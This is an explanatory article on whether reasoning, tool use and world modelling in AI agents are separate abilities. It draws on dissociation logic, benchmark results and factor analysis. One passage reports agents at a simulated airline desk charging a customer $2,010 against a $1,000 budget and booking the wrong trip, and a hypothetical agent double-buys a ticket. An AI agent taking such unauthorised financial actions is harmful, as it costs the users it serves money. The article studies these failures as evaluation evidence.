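# How Reasoning, Tool Use and World Modelling Relate and Come Apart in AI Systems

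## Three competences and what it means for them to come apart

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers now often run these models as agents by connecting them to a browser, a search engine or a code interpreter, giving them a goal, and letting them act over many steps. Agents draw on at least three competences, which are things a system can do reliably across a range of similar tasks. Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. Tool use means choosing, calling and interpreting external programs, and knowing when not to use them. World modelling means predicting the next state of an environment from its present state and an action.

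The best-known AI systems have some ability in reasoning, tool use and world modelling, which makes it easy to treat the three as one competence. Whether they have to develop together is an open question with practical consequences. If they rise and fall together, a laboratory can learn something about an agent's foresight by measuring its reasoning. Otherwise, an agent could pass every mathematics test and still be unable to predict what pressing a button will do.

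### One booking, three ways to fail

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and hotel on a travel website for a trip from New York to Seattle, leaving on Friday and returning on Monday, for at most 1,000 dollars in total. The flight costs 430 dollars and the hotel costs 200 dollars a night.

An agent can fail in reasoning alone. It might search the site properly and understand what every button does, but count two nights instead of three. It then calculates a total of 830 dollars instead of 1,030 and books a trip the user cannot afford.

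The agent might also get the nights and the sum right but enter Monday as the departure date. Or it might call a cheapest-trip function that the site does not offer. Researchers call this last error tool hallucination, a term that covers both calling a tool that does not exist and using an irrelevant one as if it could answer the request.

World modelling can also fail on its own. Suppose an agent does its sums correctly and makes its calls in the right order, but the confirmation page loads slowly. The agent presses "Pay" again without foreseeing that this will buy a second ticket. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses almost this case, the repeated purchase of a non-refundable flight, to illustrate what an agent without a world model gets wrong. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but a submitted form or completed payment has effects that last whatever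 the agent does next, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out.

Recorded failures are harder to classify than invented ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists unsafe actions that agents took at a simulated airline service desk. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a user whose budget was $1,000. Another, running DeepSeek-V3, booked a round trip between New York and San Francisco although it had stated that the return flight started in Seattle. The second error arose somewhere between the correct statement and the tool call that followed. The overcharge is harder to trace, because bad addition, a wrong argument in a call, or a failure to foresee what the booking would cost could each have produced it.

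A success rate for whole trips shows even less about why an agent failed. In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave agents six search tools and asked for itineraries that met a budget and other constraints. GPT-4 met every constraint in 0.6% of the tasks. The failures included wrong arguments in tool calls, endless loops and plans that lost track of several constraints at once. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but a single pass rate is just as ambiguous for them.

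### Knowing the present state and predicting the next one

A case in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) shows why world modelling needs a careful definition. An agent had to reduce a product's price by 10% on a simulated shop website. It calculated the new price correctly and entered it, but instead of saving, it reduced the price again and kept reducing it until step 30.

The agent's arithmetic was correct, so the error lay elsewhere. The agent may have lost track of the present state, in which the price was already lower but unsaved. Or it may have had the present state right but failed to predict that "Save" would finish the job while another edit would spoil it. The paper describes agents that become confused about which step they have reached, which fits the first explanation somewhat better, but we can't tell from the log alone.

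These are failures of two different things, a state representation and a world model. A state representation is an internal encoding of how things are now. A world model, in the sense used from here on, predicts what an action will change. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), an encoder φ turns the history *h* of observations and actions into a representation, *z* = φ(*h*). Predicting what happens next requires a further model, p(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *z*ₜ, *a*ₜ), which gives the probability of each next representation given the present one and the action *a*. A booking agent whose activations encode "ticket in the basket, not yet paid" has a state representation. It has a world model if it can also predict that pressing "Pay" will charge the card. A researcher who reads the basket's contents from the network's activations has therefore found only a state representation.

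Accurate prediction can also mislead. Zhu gives the example of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, which makes the next representation perfectly predictable but useless. A world model helps the booking agent only if its states include what matters for the decision, such as whether the card has already been charged.

The action matters as much as the state. A model trained on web sessions with no record of what visitors clicked learns only what usually comes next. Most people who reach a payment page go on to pay, so the model might predict a confirmation page whether the agent presses "Pay" or "Back". Zhu's definition of a world model is broad enough to include such predictors, and state representations as well. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, puts predicting the next state from a state and an action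 at the core of the term. This narrower sense is the one that separates the failures above.

A policy, by contrast, is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given its goal and what it has observed. An agent that has learned never to press "Pay" twice avoids the double purchase without predicting anything. Some designs separate policy from prediction. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), the agent proposes several actions, and a world model predicts the page that would follow each one before the agent executes any. Most agents have no separate part for prediction, so one has to infer from their behaviour whether they predict anything.

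### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. This objective doesn't explicitly involve environments, but text is full of actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that a network can implicitly learn from next-token prediction both how to act and what follows from acting. For example, a travel forum complaint about a double charge contains information about what a payment button does.

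Further training on example requests and good responses teaches the model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the better scores more likely. Much of the training in reasoning uses mathematics and programming because the checker can often verify the final answer automatically. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that a longer explanation does not prove better reasoning, since a model can imitate the look of a worked solution while making an error near the start.

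To run the model as an agent, an application puts it in a loop. The application sends the model the user's goal and a description of each available tool, including the arguments the tool accepts. The model writes a structured request, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The application checks the request, runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit.

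The model never executes a tool itself. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory and instructions, so a test of tool use measures both the model and the harness. For example, a clearer description of the date field could fix the booking agent's search without changing the model's weights.

### What a dissociation can prove

A dissociation is a case in which one competence is present, or changes, without another. The idea of using dissociations to tell abilities apart comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects the mind. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reviews the logic of this method and the cases of two famous patients.

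After surgeons removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a man known as HM, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. He could still repeat six digits in order, so his short-term memory worked. The dominant theory of the 1960s could explain this: information reaches long-term memory by way of short-term memory, and HM had lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Under the theory this was impossible, as Shallice told Warrington when she first described the case to him.

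KF mattered so much because a theory had implied that a case like his could not exist. A single good counterexample can refute any claim that one competence requires another. If one agent reliably booked trips across a wide range of sites but demonstrably could not predict what its actions do, it would refute the claim that reliable booking requires a world model. Showing that two competences are separate takes more than one such case, because the task the agent fails may simply be harder than the one it passes.

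Suppose a model scores 90% on a reasoning test and 30% on a test of next-state prediction, in which a system receives a state and an action and must say what follows. These scores don't show that the model can reason but lacks a world model, because a single ability could produce both if the tests differ in difficulty. If that ability has strength 60 on some scale, and the model solves exactly those questions whose difficulty is below 60, it will get these scores when 90 of the 100 reasoning questions and 30 of the 100 prediction questions are below that mark. An easier prediction test could even reverse the gap. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones; nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

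Chae and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They showed language models a web page and the correct action, then asked which of two pages came next, the true one or a similarly worded page from the same session. Four models from 2024 averaged 54.75%, where guessing gives 50%, and the paper concludes that they lacked a world model. People did far better, so the questions were answerable. But the test was made hard on purpose by using similar pages as wrong answers, and a low score on a hard test cannot show whether the models lacked a separate competence or had too little of a general one.

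A second model changes the argument, provided it takes the same two tests. The scores below are invented.

| Pattern | Model A: reasoning | Model A: prediction | Model B: reasoning | Model B: prediction | Could one ability that raises both scores explain it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Opposite profiles | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Crossover | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 | No |

A single ability could explain the row of opposite profiles, so the row isn't strong evidence for two abilities. Each model gets its higher score on a different test, but Model A leads on both. A may simply have more of the one ability, with reasoning scores falling steeply as that ability shrinks and prediction scores falling gently.

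In the crossover, model A leads on reasoning and model B leads on prediction. Suppose both scores depended on a single ability, and more of it never lowered either score. A's lead in reasoning would then mean that A has more of the ability than B, while B's lead in prediction would mean the opposite, so a single ability cannot explain both results. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives this proof for experiments on visual awareness, and it also works with models in place of experimental conditions. The argument holds however hard the tests are, because making the prediction test harder lowers both models' scores but cannot put B in front. Both models do better at reasoning than at prediction, but the argument depends only on which model leads on each test. The rest of the argument uses "double dissociation" in this sense, meaning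 a pair of cases in which one system is better at one task and the other system is better at another.

The proof depends on conditions that are easy to break in AI. Both models must take the tests on equal terms. If A's harness describes the tools badly, B's lead may be due to the harness rather than the models. The differences must also be larger than chance would produce, and a five-point gap on a hundred questions often isn't. Anyone who searches dozens of models and benchmarks for a pair that crosses over will probably find one, even if only by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) reports apparent double dissociations in an artificial network with only one mechanism, and explains them as the expected tails of a bell curve of performance.

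Inferring two separate abilities from a double dissociation also assumes that more of an ability never lowers a score. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, note that a theorist can devise a single process that mimics a double dissociation. For example, a tendency to deliberate at length might raise a system's score on mathematics and lower its score on a booking site that logs slow users out.

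Even a sound crossover is consistent with several explanations. Davies describes a system of two parts in which both tasks use both parts, but to different degrees, so damage to one part hurts the first task more and damage to the other hurts the second more. He also repeats Shallice's example of two people with blind spots in different places. Each can see where the other cannot, but nobody would conclude that the two patches of the visual field depend on separate faculties. Differences in training data could produce a similar pattern in language models. A model trained on many airline websites and few proofs may cross over with one trained on many proofs and few airline websites. Davies concludes that a double dissociation shifts the balance of evidence between theories without proving one of them. That seems about right for AI systems too, since a good crossover rules out the simplest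 one-ability account but doesn't establish what should replace it.

### Across systems, during training, inside a network

We can also compare a single model before and after training, instead of two finished systems. If RL on mathematics problems raises its reasoning score but doesn't change its next-state prediction score, that is a single dissociation, and the prediction test may just be too hard to show an improvement. If the prediction score falls while the reasoning score rises, the crossover argument applies, with the earlier and later versions of the model in place of A and B.

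Behaviour alone cannot show that two competences are separate inside a network, because that is a claim about mechanism. Researchers test it by damaging, or lesioning, parts of the network. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to attention, which carries information between positions in the text, produces a different profile of language symptoms from damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each position by itself. It also warns against equating these parts with areas of the human brain. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct circuits for different language functions, although the effects of the lesions depended on the training data of the classifier that guided them. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) instead treats a component that a model lacks by design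 as the lesion, which makes the removal exact. All this work concerns language, so it offers methods for studying reasoning, tool use and world modelling but does not show whether those three are separate.

Two competences can be separate at one level but not at another. They could use separate circuits and still improve together because the same training feeds both. They could also share most of their circuitry, yet one model could be better at the first and another at the second because of a small part that isn't shared. Separate competences aren't necessarily strong, either. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the machinery for correct language is distinct from the machinery for using language to get things done, which models are worse at. It notes that if the two are already distinct, separating them may not be enough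 to fix the weakness.

There are four competing views of how reasoning, tool use and world modelling relate. The first is that a single general ability drives all three, and the main evidence is that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together across models. The second is that the competences are distinct but advance together because they are trained together. Chu and colleagues give one reason for this, which is that better prediction helps an agent act, and the agent's experience in turn improves the prediction. The third, stronger view is that any sufficiently capable agent must have a world model. Zhu says only that effective action may require one, while others have tried to prove the requirement as a theorem. The fourth is that the three competences are separate, and each can grow, stall or fail while the others do not.

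## How each competence is tested, and how the tests mix them

Most of the evidence for or against these four views comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Passing a benchmark often takes two or all three of the competences, even though people usually describe it as a test of one.

### Closed-book mathematics and logic

In a closed-book test of reasoning, a model receives a problem but no tools, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, suits this method because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's working usually doesn't count toward its score. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note that researchers typically judge reasoning by outputs because the models are still largely black boxes.

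A correct answer may also come from memory. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. One possible explanation is that the older problems were in the models' training data.

Logic problems with invented vocabulary reduce this risk. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models the truth tables of logical operators, some under made-up names. BLIF, for example, is true only when its first input is true and its second is false. The models then evaluated chains of up to ten operators, such as ((A BLIF B) BLIF C) BLIF D. GPT-4o got 99.5% of the five-operator chains right, whether the names were familiar or made up. The reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98% on every group of operators at every length, so this test can't distinguish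 it from a stronger model.

Scoring only the final answer can also hide correct reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on chains of seven operators. In all 31, every written step was right but the declared answer was wrong. When Rao and colleagues showed the model each chain again in a new conversation and asked for the last value computed, it answered correctly every time.

These problems are about as close to pure reasoning as a test can get, but the model still has to carry a running value from one step to the next, much as a booking agent has to track what is in its basket.

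### Function calls and simulated service desks

The simplest test of tool use is a single call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions. For single calls, a program checks the function's name and each argument against a list of accepted answers. A booking agent would pass by calling the flight search with New York, Seattle and the right Friday, without having to predict what the search would return. In some tasks no function fits, and the model passes by not calling one.

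Later versions of the leaderboard added multi-turn conversations, in which the checker also inspects the state of a simulated system after the calls. The fourth version added web search and memory. A model could be excellent at single calls but poor at keeping track of a long conversation, so a score means little without the version and category.

The benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench), from the company Sierra, tests whole conversations. One language model plays a customer, and the agent must follow a written company policy while it reads and changes records through tools. A program then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. One setting is the airline desk where agents overcharged a customer and booked the wrong trip. A successor, τ²-bench, adds telephone support in which the customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting, so the agent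 has to keep track of changes it didn't make.

Passing one of these conversations can require all three competences. The agent may have to work out whether a ticket qualifies for a refund, call the right function with the right booking number, and foresee that cancelling will release the seat. As with the travel itineraries, a failed run doesn't show which competence was missing.

τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts at every task would get through eight in a row only 43% of the time. For a company that handles the same request many times a day, this figure is more useful than the average.

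A correct result also doesn't prove that the tool contributed to it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) used five benchmarks to examine six models that call tools while answering questions about images. In some runs, the model called a tool but didn't use the evidence it returned. In others, the model used the evidence but planned its calls badly. A minority of well-calibrated runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, so the average made tool use look more widely effective than it was.

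### Next-state prediction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested next-state prediction in five text-based environments, including a simulated household called ALFWorld and an online shop called WebShop. Their main measure is exact match. The model receives the true history up to some point and the next action, and must both reproduce the environment's next message and correctly predict whether the task is now complete.

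Exact match is much stricter than the two-way choice that Chae and colleagues used, since a guess at a whole message almost never matches. It can also reject predictions that are right in substance, because a text environment can often describe the same state in several ways. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores in the text-adventure game TextWorld as a lower bound.

The wording problem matters for anyone looking for dissociations. The table gives ALFWorld results in per cent. The last column is each model's success rate when it acted as the agent in the real environment.

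| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, three examples | Success as an agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.2 | 63.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 67.1 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 82.0 |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini predicts better than GPT-5 but acts far worse. With only three worked examples, GPT-5 predicts better too, so the apparent double dissociation disappears. GPT-5 probably learned how ALFWorld words its messages from these examples, rather than how a household works.

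Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also cross over, and they still do when the examples are included. That crossover may be real, but GPT-5 gained 32 points from the examples, so wording could easily explain some of the remaining ten-point gap as well.

Training removes most of the difficulty in the structured environments. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recorded interactions. It then scored 99.9% in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, but only 79.1% in WebShop, where search results are far more varied.

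A model that predicts single steps accurately from a true history may still fail to simulate a whole task, where each prediction feeds the next. To test this, Li and colleagues let an agent carry out a task in the simulated world, then replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. With the trained Qwen model as the simulator, this consistency ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld but only 0.67 in WebShop.

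The ratio should be reported with the two success rates it compares, because a model can score well on it while rarely succeeding. GPT-4o-mini scored a perfect 1.00 in ALFWorld with both success rates at 7.7%. The ratio measures something different from WorldTest and ARC-AGI-3, which test how well a system learns an unfamiliar environment, and from the inductive bias probe, which examines what a model assumes when it generalises from little data.

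### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and it can't repair them, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, the chance of a perfect run is *p*ᵀ, where *p* is the accuracy per step and *T* is the number of steps.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how quickly this becomes a problem. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

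| Disks | Moves | Perfect runs at 99% accuracy a move | Perfect runs at 99.9% accuracy a move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Plotted against the number of disks, the 99% column looks like a sudden collapse between five and eight disks, although the accuracy per move never changes. To solve ten disks 90% of the time, a model could make only about one error in 9,700 moves. A program of a few lines solves the puzzle exactly, because it only has to state the three-part rule above and the computer carries it out without errors.

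A long test therefore magnifies small differences. Two models whose accuracy per move differs by less than one percentage point can score almost equally on three disks but very differently on ten. Someone comparing a short reasoning test with a long tool-use test could mistake this effect for a gap between the two competences.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test large reasoning models, which are language models that have had RL training and write long chains of thought before answering. The models had no tools and had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm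 in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

Within days of the paper's release in June 2025, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some models' outputs stated that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also pointed out that another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, yet the test counted models as failing those cases. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models produced one with very high accuracy, although he calls these tests preliminary and ran too few for firm statistics.

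Output limits can make a model appear to fail at reasoning. Rao and colleagues produced drops of 30 to 54 points on their logic problems just by cutting answers off at 256 tokens. But output limits can't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi results. Lawsen's own estimate is that the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to solve the puzzle with 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move on eight disks comes at around move 40 of 255, long before the model reaches the limit. They also note that models already fail River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable.

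However, compounding would produce an early first error. A model that gets 98% of moves right makes its first error within 34 moves about half the time, regardless of the number of disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for only the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks relabelled at random so that memorised answers wouldn't help. Accuracy fell as the requested part grew longer, in line with a formula for the accumulation of small random errors. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning.

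It would also explain why including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference, since restating a rule doesn't help if the model has already learned it. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a deterministic system can also be wrong in a small share of positions.

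A list of moves isn't enough to determine what kind of mistake a model made. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. The paper labels this a failure to manage the state. But the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move, so at move 23 the model had also lost its place in the algorithm.

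*LEAD* (2026) uses a better format, in which the model must write both the move and the resulting state. A checker can then count wrong moves separately from wrong predictions. In one condition, the model receives only the current state and makes a single move, so it has no long history to keep track of.

### What changed when the models got help

Several follow-up studies did part of the work for the model. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, always starting from the current position. It still ran into trouble on Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was at most part of the problem. Size alone is also a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. On River Crossing, the model solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but struggled most with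 five pairs and a boat that held three.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, went further and turned each move into a tool call. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new state, so the model did not have to predict it. Performance collapsed with fewer disks than before, and the models got stuck in loops, repeatedly returning to the same positions. If poor state tracking had been the only obstacle, this help should have removed it. They suggest that writing the whole solution at once may have let models recite a memorised sequence. The study tested only two models, with one run per condition.

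A code interpreter had the opposite effect. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) tested two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models five times on each puzzle. Without tools, none solved a puzzle with nine or more disks. When the models wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it, all four solved every size up to 13 disks in all five attempts. When they wrote pseudocode and worked through it themselves, they again failed every puzzle with nine or more disks. The models knew the rule but couldn't carry it out hundreds of times without a mistake.

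All four models failed Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, at every size tested, with or without tools. The River Crossing results are doubtful. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved four in five attempts with 7 to 13 pairs, but they also say they kept the original boat sizes, which make these puzzles unsolvable.

Shojaee and colleagues left tools out on purpose. They compare tool use to a mathematics exam in which a student lets software do the integration and gets the right answer without showing understanding. The comparison is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, since the program is a standard beginner's exercise that a model could recall. But their own test required hundreds of flawless moves, and failing it doesn't show a lack of understanding. The two tests measure different abilities, stating the method in Python and executing it move by move. Researchers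 still use the puzzle to study long execution. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among nine tasks for models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### Four ways to pull the competences apart

The easiest design to run compares scores across many models. It can show whether models that reason well also tend to predict well, and it can reveal cases where two models swap rank between tests, which a single ability can't explain. But it doesn't explain why two scores rise together. Newer models are often larger and have had more training of every kind, which would raise both scores. Two long tests may also correlate because small mistakes lower the score on both. Once most models score near 100% on a test, as o3-mini does on the logic chains, the remaining differences are too small to correlate strongly with other scores.

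Testing the same model with and without a tool keeps the weights fixed, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. The Hanoi follow-ups do this. If a tool takes over one part of a task and the score rises sharply, that part was limiting the model. If the score doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the part may not have mattered or the model may not have known how to use the tool.

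A tool can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that a code interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points while the models' written reasoning became shallower, and that reasoning tended to be less coherent when models called the tool more often. Adding a tool also changes the prompt and the answer format, so a careful study would include a tool that returns nothing useful, to see how much of the effect comes from those changes alone.

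Researchers can also train one competence and measure the others before and after. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) does this by training reasoning and measuring tool hallucination on tasks where the model has either no tool or only an irrelevant one. Because researchers control the training, this design can show that it caused a change, which a comparison of finished models can't. But training on mathematics may also make a model write at greater length, follow instructions less closely or forget things it knew. Giving a second copy of the model the same amount of training on something unrelated helps separate these side effects from the effect of better reasoning. Even with this control, two competences improving together doesn't prove that they use the same mechanisms inside the model.

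The remaining design disables parts of the network, as in the lesion studies of language, and is the only one that directly tests mechanism. *LEAD*'s format would suit it because it yields two scores from the same run. Silencing one group of components might make a model misstate the positions of the disks while it still chose good moves from any position it was given, and silencing another group might do the reverse. That result would be strong evidence that choosing moves and predicting their results depend on partly different components, at least for this puzzle.

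A single lesion that ruins both competences would show much less, because damage to a part that handles all text would have the same effect. A lesion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may take over the work of the missing part.

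## Do correlated benchmark scores show one general ability?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests were also positively correlated, and he proposed that a single underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained the correlations. If something similar explains language models' scores, then reasoning, tool use and world modelling are largely one ability measured in three ways.

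### How many tests become one number

Suppose researchers give a large group of models three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. They rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Because all the correlations are the same, the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is then a third of the sum of the nine entries in the correlation table. Three entries are 1 and six are 0.8, so the variance is 7.8/3 = 2.6. The first component therefore accounts for 87% of the total variance, and the other two components have a variance of 0.2 each.

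When *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. Even three uncorrelated tests would give it a 33% share. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the share is 87% with three tests and 81% with thirty. A large share therefore mostly reflects the average correlation between the tests, and using fewer tests raises it further.

Factor analysis is a closely related method that models each score as a multiple of a hidden common factor plus a part specific to that test. The multiple is called the test's loading. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading is √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance. Principal components give 87% because they also include some of the variance specific to each test.

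Researchers also have to decide how many components to keep. They usually use parallel analysis, in which they run the same calculation on random data of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than chance would produce.

### The case for a single ability

Models show a stronger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in human samples.

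None of those tests involved tools. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, including two that involve tools. τ-bench simulates a service desk, and in Terminal-Bench an agent works through a computer's command line. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance.

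Released models that reason well generally also use tools well. The AIME mathematics contest loads on the factor at 0.87, Terminal-Bench at 0.83 and τ-bench, which tests service-desk work, at 0.82. Multiplying the AIME and τ-bench loadings gives an implied correlation of about 0.71, so scores on one predict about half the variance in scores on the other.

The pattern also holds over a wider range of tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this score reproduces the individual benchmark scores quite well. In the underlying data, the first principal component explains about half the variance. Its largest weights are all positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, and fall on tests as different as graduate-level science, software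 repair, games and computer-aided design.

The way language models are trained also makes a general ability plausible. Epoch AI recalls that early models trained only to predict the next token of ordinary web text began to beat systems built for particular language tasks. Nobody had trained the models separately for each task, so improvement in one general skill is a natural explanation.

Ilić and Gignac's data contradict the strict version of the claim, that scores reflect only one ability and noise. A single factor scored 0.814 on a measure of fit for which they required 0.95. They had to add a second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between some pairs of tests. Nine of their 12 tests also came from one benchmark, MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and three of those nine drew on the same set of elementary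 mathematics questions. Some of the high average correlation must come from that overlap. The data are still consistent with a weaker claim, that one ability explains most of the correlation between scores.

### The same scores without a single ability

A large first component can arise without a common cause. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that tests would correlate if each drew on many small, independent elements of the mind and the samples overlapped. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each of three tests draws on a random 800 of them. Any two tests will then share about 640 skills, and their scores will correlate at 640/800, or 0.8. As in the example above, the first component accounts for 87% of the variance, even though there is no general ability.

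Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates psychometric *g*, a statistic that summarises scores, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would cause them. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, illustrates the causal view of measurement with a table whose length causes the reading on a ruler. The case for a single ability has so far concerned only the statistic.

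Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce correlated benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for progress on all of them at once. A laboratory might buy mathematics problems, simulated service desks and programming tasks in the same year, and its next model would improve at all three.

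The contingent world also has precedents. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, could only play Go. Today's developers spend heavily on specialised data, including RL environments for particular industries, which seems odd if a single ability would improve performance on every task. Epoch AI points out that this spending isn't decisive evidence, because training in those environments might still generalise very well.

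Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether or not they reflect one general ability, so any evidence has to come from the variation that the first principal component doesn't explain. Epoch AI's second component has positive weights on agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task by acting. These include simulated office work (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It has negative weights on video understanding (−0.35), the visual physics test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems (−0.26).

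A colleague of the article's author recognised Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in this list. The five highest-scoring models on the component are all versions of Claude. The five lowest all come from OpenAI and include both the small GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger GPT-5, so the component clearly doesn't track general strength. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, although it should have in a purely deep world.

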